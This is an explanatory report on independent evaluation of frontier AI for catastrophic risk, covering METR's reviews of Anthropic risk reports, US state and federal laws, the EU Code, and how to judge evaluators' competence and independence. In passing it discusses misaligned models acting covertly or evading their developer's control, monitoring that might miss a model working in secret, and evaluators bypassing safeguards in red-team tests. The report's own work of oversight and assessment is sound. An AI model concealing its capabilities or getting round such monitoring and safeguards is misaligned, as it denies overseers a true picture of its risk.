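# Independent evaluation of frontier AI for catastrophic risk: choosing a qualified and independent evaluator, and how often to repeat the work

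## What an independent evaluation is and who now requires one

In an independent evaluation, an outside body examines a frontier AI developer's models, safeguards or claims about risk and reaches its own conclusion. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. This report covers evaluations of catastrophic risk, the danger that a model materially contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. Developers assess this risk themselves and publish the results. Outside bodies now check part of that work, mostly by private agreement with the developer. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require one kind of outside check.

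METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of such a check. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, like its weaker models, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. From 6 March, a small METR team read a confidential supplement to the report, which included the survey questions, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also had METR's earlier measurements of Opus 4.6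 on software tasks.

The survey was weak support. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Anthropic contacted the five people who had first chosen a different answer, then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the correction.

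METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. A model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, with people choosing only the overall direction, could already speed up AI progress enormously.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established it. The evaluators were persuaded largely by their own test results and by months of public use in which no one credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. If they had seen only the original report, they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

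### The documents under examination

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, describes the small set of documents that evaluators work with. In a published safety framework, the developer explains how it evaluates each catastrophic risk, how it decides whether to develop or deploy a model, and which officer is responsible for implementing the framework. A system card accompanies a model's release and covers the tests, their results, the model's capabilities and limits, and any change the release makes to earlier judgements of risk.

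In a periodic risk report, the developer assesses how much risk remains from all its models together once its safeguards are in place. Under Anthropic's proposal, the report would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than those it sells. This fills a gap, because a model that is never released to the public may never get a system card, even though the developer can use it for months to write code and run experiments.

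A risk report is more an argument than a table of scores, so an outsider can accept some of its claims and dispute others. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, contains eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later ones concern harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about and from kinds it may have missed.

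Developers usually publish these reports with some passages removed, so it matters which version the evaluator reads. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions about it.

### Capability tests, compliance audits and risk assessments

People use "evaluation" for at least three exercises that answer different questions, and much confusion about what an evaluator has established comes from treating them as the same.

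A capability test measures what a model can do. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities, so METR had to rely on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

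The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several forms of capability test. Automatically graded questions take the fewest resources. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Experts may also probe the model by hand, or researchers may compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. None of these tests measures risk directly. To estimate risk from a score, an evaluator needs a detailed account of how the capability could lead to harm, covering who would use it, for what, and which obstacle it would remove.

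A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law, or its own safety framework, requires. Illinois has made these audits compulsory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and must explain each deviation. Passing does not show that the risk is low, because a company can pass by following a lax framework to the letter. A company can also fail for publishing a change to its framework too late, even if its models are harmless.

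A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe harm from a developer's models is, given the safeguards the developer actually has. It draws on capability tests but also needs facts about the company, such as where models run, what they have access to and who would notice if one misbehaved. METR (2025) announced that it planned to scale up this work across the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the evaluators assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies over a single month.

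In practice, evaluations don't always fit these definitions neatly. When an evaluator reviews a risk report, the developer makes the case and the evaluator criticises it, which takes less work than building an independent case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Even a pre-release evaluation may involve little testing by the evaluator. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee) and on what it already knew about trends. It added a small number of its own tests over 10 business days. A reader told only that an independent body "evaluated" a model cannot tell how much of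 the evidence was independent.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. California uses the same measure. New York adopted a threshold of 100 people, according to Levi and colleagues.

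The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Damage from a stock market fall, for example, would not count merely because it exceeded a billion dollars.

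Because of the "single incident" condition, a model that helped many criminals each do modest damage could cause far more than $1 billion in losses without meeting the definition. A draft federal proposal released in June 2026 omits the condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes in comparing the draft with the state laws.

Evaluators and developers tend to sort the field by subject instead. Anthropic's proposal has four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research does not kill anyone by itself, but Anthropic includes it because it could accelerate or amplify the other three risks, for instance if AI systems improved their successors faster than anyone could build safeguards for them. The state laws do not list it among the routes to harm. METR has done much of its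 reviewing in this area, so some of the best-documented evaluations so far concern a risk that the statutes cover only indirectly.

### Why self-assessment is thought insufficient

The usual objection to developers assessing their own models is that they have a conflict of interest, since a finding of high risk may delay a product or oblige the company to pay for stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute adds that a second team, choosing its own risks and methods, may find capabilities and weaknesses that the developer missed. Any outsider starts at a disadvantage, however, because the developer knows its models best. Anthropic, itself a developer, writes that "self-assessment is not enough", but concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

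The February survey shows how a company could bias its own evaluation without acting in bad faith. Anthropic told respondents beforehand that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether a model had a dangerous level of capability, and it followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that those conversations put strong pressure on anyone. Still, each of these choices could push the result in the same direction, and people inside a company are badly placed to notice.

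Emphasis can also differ between the private and public versions of a report. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unredacted text gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was consistent with this but sounded more certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

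Even so, an outside evaluation is not a certificate of safety. Before it changed its name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for that. An outsider's conclusion can also be hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers got METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still had to take much of it on trust.

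### The main evaluators

METR focuses on how much AI systems can do on their own, especially in AI research, and the resulting risks. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against the people who run them. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds open tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse and for autonomous action, and checks how strong their safeguards are. Its US counterpart, in the Department of Commerce, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently and is now called CAISSI.

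### Who is covered, and by what

Most of the rules identify developers by the computing power used to train a model and by the company's revenue. In Illinois, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Levi and colleagues report that California and New York use the same two thresholds, and that New York adds a third of more than $100 million in computing costs. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

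Anthropic proposes a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, together with either $500 million a year in revenue from AI or $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that trains very capable models but sells almost nothing. A covered developer would have to hire an evaluator to assess the risk itself, which is much more than Illinois requires.

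The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers can show that they meet the resulting duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories commit to independent external evaluation of such models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

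In the US Congress, the June discussion draft would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the government. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the IVO would verify compliance and also assess whether the developer's efforts were adequate to the risk. The draft kept the 10²⁶ figure but set a revenue floor of $50 million even for ordinary "frontier developers". This part of the draft then became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill includes independent audits and duties that increase with the developer's size. One co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, described coverage as tied to spending on AI research and development, so the bill may not use the draft's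 revenue figures. The sponsors also want a single national standard to replace differing state rules, which puts the Illinois audit in some doubt.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord sets no thresholds and covers only its signatories. They agreed that an external auditor or evaluator should assess whether a company's internal controls are working, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

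| Regime | Type | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | EU law with a voluntary code | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | Act 2024, Code July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State law | In force from January 2026 | September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Signed | December 2025 |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Company's proposal for legislation | Published | June 2026 |
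| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Signed; in force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal bill | Introduced in the House | July 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Signed by six companies | September 2026 |

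## Deciding whether an evaluator is qualified

An evaluator who is qualified for one job may not be qualified for another. A team that measures how well a model breaks into computers may know nothing about growing a virus, and may never have examined how a company decides to release a model. Whoever commissions the work should therefore start from the conclusion the evaluator will have to sign and work out which skills it requires. Few organisations have all the expertise that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets as a minimum, which is deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge for subjects such as biological weapons.

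### The competences and how to check them

Capability elicitation means finding out what a model can do by adjusting its instructions, settings and tools. An evaluator who does this badly may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it only had a poor prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, describes working habits that a client can check. Evaluators should split their test questions into three non-overlapping sets. As a rule of thumb, they use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning. Tuning on the final questions is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Evaluators should also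 keep full logs, record the settings they discarded, and read transcripts of failed runs, where a model may have misread the task or subtly refused it.

A client can ask for all of this from one past evaluation. As a harder check, the client can have the candidate repeat a published test on a model anyone can download and explain any difference from the published score.

An evaluator's domain knowledge shows most clearly when they criticise a test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, a reviewer should be able to tell whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Similarly, a cyber reviewer should be able to tell whether a "capture the flag" exercise tests real attacks or puzzle-solving. A client could give the candidate such a test and ask what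 it misses, which takes more effort than checking CVs but gives stronger evidence.

Cyber expertise is easier to find than biological expertise, because companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Some of the information relevant to national security threats is secret, so a private evaluator with excellent biologists may still not know which obstacles stop real attackers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such information.

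An evaluator needs to be skilled at attacking safeguards to judge whether they hold. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, since surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a safeguard works. The best evidence of a candidate's competence is a record of bypassing safeguards and describing the attacks well enough for the developer to repeat them.

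Evaluators judge an organisation's decisions by reading governance records, interviewing staff and checking whether the evidence for an argument supports its conclusion. METR's criticism of the Anthropic staff survey is a good example of this skill, as it required close reading and some understanding of survey design, but no knowledge of biology or hacking. A client can look for similar criticisms in a candidate's past reports, or give the candidate an old risk report with a known flaw to see whether they find it.

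The last competence is security. An evaluator may have access to an unreleased model, or to biological test questions whose answers are too dangerous to publish. This competence is the easiest to certify because information security already has its own auditors and certificates. A client can ask for a current certificate and the results of an outside penetration test, but neither is evidence that the evaluator can evaluate AI models well.

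### Why good testers and good auditors can both fall short

The International Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Its guide to these tests doesn't cover interpreting results, attacking safeguards, studying whether a model helps people do harm, or measuring how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole guide and still have no experience of most of the work in a risk assessment.

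In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, the evaluator checks all the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. A skilled tester may be able to show that a model scored 30% on a hard task, but not whether the company's monitoring would catch the model doing that task in secret.

An accounting firm has nearly the opposite profile. It knows how to gather evidence, doubt what managers say and stand behind a written opinion. It can establish that a safety team ran every test in its framework and that the right officer approved the release, which is much of the work in a compliance audit. But it cannot elicit a model's capabilities or make a sound holistic judgement, because that judgement depends on whether the tests were any good. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field whose expertise is split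 between these two communities. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), so it has a stake in the argument, but people in both communities say much the same.

### A lead auditor with specialist subcontractors

As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose dividing the work among specialists under a lead auditor, who sets the scope, coordinates the specialists and answers for the whole audit, including its conclusions. A large professional services firm could lead and hire a specialised AI evaluator, or several organisations could form a consortium. The contracts pass the lead's obligations down to each subcontractor. The lead also needs to see the results of any separate security assessment, because a conventional security firm might check for stolen data while nobody checks whether an attacker has tampered with a model's training data.

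When several organisations share an evaluation, each may assume that another has covered a problem. The lead auditor may also sign a subcontractor's work without being able to judge it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, and cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. Signing gives the lead a reason to ask specialists hard questions, but not the knowledge to do so. The lead therefore needs at least one person in each field who can challenge the specialist's report, even if that person could not have written it.

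Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), he argues that an audit team should have expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot examine a role that none of its members understands. If a developer has people who prepare training data, run the training, build monitoring and secure the model's parameters, the auditors need someone with expertise in each of those jobs.

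There are probably too few qualified people today to meet this demand for every large developer at once. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would examine, which shrinks the pool further. The Illinois audit duty will make the shortage worse because it begins on the same day, 1 January 2028, for every company that already counts as a large frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting from universities, where graduate students and researchers already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

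Chiodo's rule concerns roles rather than headcount, so one specialist could serve on several audits in turn. METR's small team found serious flaws in Anthropic's evidence without having a counterpart for every role at the company. Auditors seem to need a full set of counterparts only if they claim to have covered everything. The rule works well as a checklist, in which the auditors list the developer's roles, mark those with no counterpart on their own team, and state in the report that they did not examine the work done in those roles.

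### What the laws and the EU code require

In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in the state's bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments then clarified who could do the work. As amended, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Levi and colleagues confirm that the enacted law kept a competence requirement.

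This standard excludes few candidates. An accounting firm that has hired a frontier safety expert as a contractor could argue that it meets the standard. The text does not mention biology or cyber security, and no official approves the auditor beforehand. The audit report must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, so a regulator can find out afterwards who did the work. This arrangement may be tolerable for a compliance audit, but a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected after the amendments that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements.

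The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), has two standards in the text its sponsor released in July. For annual compliance audits of large developers, it repeats the Illinois wording almost exactly. Under the stricter standard, "very large" developers must hire a federally licensed IVO. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

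To get the licence, an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan names the IVO's benchmarks and methods, explains how they will keep pace with changes in technology, and gives the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks can advise on the decision. The bill also adopts the lead auditor model, under which an IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment but stays fully responsible for it, and the subcontractor must meet the same rules. In each report, a senior official of the IVO signs a statement certifying that the IVO was qualified to do the assessment.

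One licence condition looks impossible to meet if read literally. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No evaluator can ensure that, because the methods are immature and the developer controls the safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to read the phrase loosely to license anyone.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a test of individual skill. External evaluators need significant expertise in the particular systemic risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable security arrangements and, if they receive confidential information, an agreement to protect it. For evaluation teams generally, the Code lists three indicative qualifications, any one of which is enough: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published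 evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

The Code ties expertise to each risk, so a cyber specialist does not automatically qualify to evaluate biological risk. But its criteria concern model evaluations and barely cover the ability to judge a company's management. The developer also decides who meets the criteria. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody adequate, the developer may proceed without an external evaluator, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer could use this exception because it applied demanding standards in good faith or because it made little effort to search.

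### Four ways to certify competence

Under the Illinois law and the EU Code, someone judges the evaluator case by case. This can catch a mismatch that a general certificate would miss, such as a strong biology team with no experience of the safeguards on a particular model. It needs almost no setup, but each client has to repeat the assessment, and many cannot do it well. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown's field includes ordinary commercial AI, and a frontier developer can judge technical skill much better than most companies can. But the developer has little reason to prefer the most thorough evaluator, and regulators and the public have as much trouble judging evaluators as Brown's clients do.

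In accreditation, a specialised body examines evaluators against published criteria. In the programme that Brundage and colleagues recommend, a basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for subjects such as capability evaluation, cyber security and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The endorsements would expose an evaluator who is competent in one field but claims competence in all of them. Accreditation would require time, fees and paperwork, which a large firm can absorb more easily than a research group of ten people. Criteria also go out of date, because traditional standards take years to change and AI capabilities change within months. An accredited evaluator could therefore be expert in tests that every new model passes.

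Government licensing stops an unqualified evaluator before it gains access to a developer's secrets, and the developer cannot waive the requirement. Officials need enough expertise to tell a good method from a merely plausible one. If they license slowly, a few firms get the whole market. The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly addresses this problem. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the first licensed one has capacity, and the Comptroller General would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. An IVO could lose its licence for using obsolete methods.

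The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which a claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because evaluators are small compared with the possible damages and might otherwise refuse to assess the riskiest models. But the fear of being sued for careless work is also a check on competence. The bill would largely replace that check with the licence, so fewer people would have a reason to notice if the licensing office made a poor choice.

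Public ratings would show how good an evaluator is, not only whether it passed. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published analyses of auditors, with reports on the whole field at least quarterly. Raters would check whether an audit report has enough detail for someone with the same access to reproduce the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This could catch an evaluator whose standards slip after it gets a licence. Raters would need lasting funding and access to confidential reports. Without that access, they would mostly be judging how well the reports are written. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless evaluator can go for years without an obvious mistake, and raters would lack the feedback they need to make their ratings reliable.

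Whichever method a government chooses, it needs people who can assess evaluators, and they come from the same small pool as the evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors of public companies in the United States. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. This is expensive, and two auditors with the same training may share a blind spot, but it tests the first auditor's work rather than its credentials. Nobody has yet run any of these schemes for frontier AI long enough to compare results. Endorsing evaluators by specialty and repeating some of their audits seems best, since the common failure is a competent evaluator working outside its field.

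### The case from established audit firms

The White House accord does not say who qualifies as an outside auditor or evaluator. Avani Desai, who heads the cyber security assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai accepts that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

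Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that clients will always suspect an auditor paid by the company it audits, so an accreditor must oversee both to make sure they follow the rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with Sullivan's name and firm, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

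Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as a note on Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN is in the compliance business. Rules based on existing accreditation would favour firms that already have it and could shut out research groups that know more about frontier models. The argument about undercutting is still strong, because thorough elicitation is expensive and a buyer who cannot recognise it will not pay for it. Research groups also have an interest in the rules. The people listed on *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which might do the audits it recommends. A sensible test of any proposed scheme is whether it would make an established firm prove its technical skill as thoroughly as a research group must prove its procedures.

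### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator that is strong in cyber and weak in biology applies to assess a frontier developer. The client scores it from 0 to 3. It gets a 3 if it has done such work and an outsider has confirmed the quality, a 2 if it has done the work without that confirmation, a 1 if its staff can follow the work but have never led it, and a 0 if it has no relevant skill. None of the laws contains a scale like this.

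| Competence | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Full logs, separate tuning and test questions; another team reproduced its scores | 3 |
| Cyber knowledge | Experienced penetration testers; a published test that others use | 3 |
| Biology knowledge | One microbiology graduate; no biological evaluations | 1 |
| Cyber safeguards | Two bypasses that developers confirmed | 3 |
| Biological safeguards | Understands the methods but has never used them | 1 |
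| Judging organisations | One review of a risk report, which nobody has checked | 2 |
| Security | Current certificate and a good outside penetration test | 3 |

The average of about 2.3 is misleading, because skill in hacking cannot make up for ignorance of virology. The client should look at the lowest score among the competences that each conclusion needs. If that score is 3, the evaluator can sign alone. If it is 2, the evaluator needs a second, qualified signatory. If it is lower, a specialist must do the work.

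Under this rule, the evaluator can sign a report on the model's cyber capabilities and safeguards. In biology, it can run automated question sets and provide the scores, but it cannot sign a statement about whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Under the EU Code, a developer could appoint it for cyber risks but would need another evaluator for biology. Under the Illinois wording, it could probably sign a compliance audit alone, though the client should still want a second signature from someone experienced in internal controls.

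The evaluator could lead an assessment of the whole company if it hired a biology subcontractor that scores 3 and brought in that second signatory. Its one microbiology graduate is unlikely to be able to challenge the subcontractor, so it should also pay an independent biologist to review the subcontractor's findings. If it cannot find these people, it should sign a narrower report that says biology was excluded and why. Even if the cyber results are good, that report should not conclude that the developer's overall catastrophic risk is low.

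## Checking an evaluator's independence

A skilled evaluator may still have reasons to reach a convenient conclusion. To find them, a client needs to know who could reward or punish the evaluator for its findings. A developer can do so through fees or access to its models, but so can a future employer, a donor or a government. Conclusions that suit any of these parties need closer checking, though the tie doesn't make them wrong.

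### Five kinds of dependence

Free access to models can matter as much as financial ties such as fees and shares. METR runs on donations, but companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model, for its evaluations and research. A client should ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from each developer, what free access and computing it receives, and what would happen if the developer withdrew all of it after an unwelcome report. If the evaluator would have to dismiss staff or abandon its research, it depends on the developer, even if it has never charged it a fee. A fixed fee doesn't solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

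*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

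Personal ties include past jobs, hoped-for jobs, board seats, marriages and friendships. The client should get the names of everyone who can change the report's conclusions. Each of them should say when they last worked for the developer, if ever, whether they are discussing a job there, what shares or options they hold, and whether a close relative works there or sits on its board. Discussions about a future job are easy to miss because they don't appear on a CV. Banning friendships is impractical because they are so common in a small field, but nobody should review the work of a team run by a close friend.

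An evaluator may also do other business with the developer. A firm that helped design a developer's monitoring would be assessing its own work if it later evaluated that monitoring. The client should ask for a list of all the firm's recent contracts with the developer and should not let the firm evaluate anything it advised on. This check matters most for large professional firms, because they have the most other services to sell.

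Shared beliefs are harder to test because nobody can list them in a register. People who read the same authors and attend the same events may miss the same weak assumption. A client can check whether the evaluator has previously reported findings that its friends or donors would have disliked. It can also give the evidence to a competent reviewer from outside that circle and compare their conclusions.

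Political control matters mainly for government evaluators and for private ones that depend on government grants or contracts. The client should find out who can dismiss the evaluator's head, cut its budget or stop it from publishing.

An evaluator can pass all these checks and still need someone else's permission to work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement. Its questions include who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls the computing power and model access, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the work. The paper applied these questions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record did not show how long it lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position might be unable to go back and check a doubtful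 result, even if it had no conflict of interest.

### What the laws and codes require

Most of the texts deal with money more clearly than with people.

| Text | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | No financial interest in the developer | No major conflicts among the individuals doing the review |
| Illinois act | No financial interest between auditor and developer beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result | Report describes how the auditor manages staff conflicts |
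| H.R. 9925, compliance audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; fee cannot depend on the result | Report also names any staff conflicts |
| H.R. 9925, licensed evaluator (IVO) | IVO reports its funding and revenue and shows independence from the AI industry | IVO audits its own staff and leaders; a senior official certifies that it has no conflicts |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluator must be independent; details under discussion in June 2026 | Same |
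| AEF-1 | Fee cannot depend on the result; evaluator discloses financial dependence | Evaluator discloses other potential conflicts |

The Illinois rule, as set out in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, is easy to apply because a lawyer could check compliance from a contract and a list of shareholdings. But an auditor could get nearly all its income from one developer and still pass, as long as the money came as ordinary fees.

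Anthropic would also apply its rules to individuals, but it does not define a "major" conflict or say whether a large regular fee counts as a financial interest. It would require evaluators to certify their independence and possibly to give details of their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. As a developer, Anthropic has a stake in how strict these rules are.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the broadest standard for licensed IVOs, because an IVO must be independent of the whole AI industry and can lose its licence if a material change compromises that independence. The Comptroller General's yearly report would also cover IVOs' independence and any threats to it. However, the bill leaves the definition of a conflict to regulations that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write within 180 days of enactment. Developers would presumably pay the IVOs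 they hire, so the regulations can't ban all income from the industry and would have to set a limit on it instead.

The EU Code's criteria for a qualified evaluator do not cover independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on what independence and qualifications external evaluators should have. Until the Commission's AI Office settles what counts as independent, a developer that relies on the Code should write down the definition it used.

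### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 (*Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations*). The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's eight founding members: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

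SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the AEF-1 standard, explains under five headings how it meets the standard. The first is sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests models that are as close as possible to the release version. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. It states in its public reports which versions it tested and whether its access was too limited to support a conclusion.

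SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. To limit conflicts of interest, it discloses in every public report which arrangement applies, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work. To keep its analysis independent, it chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal.

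SecureBio reports which tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the model's scores and how long it had access to the model. It withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone cause biological harm, but a developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

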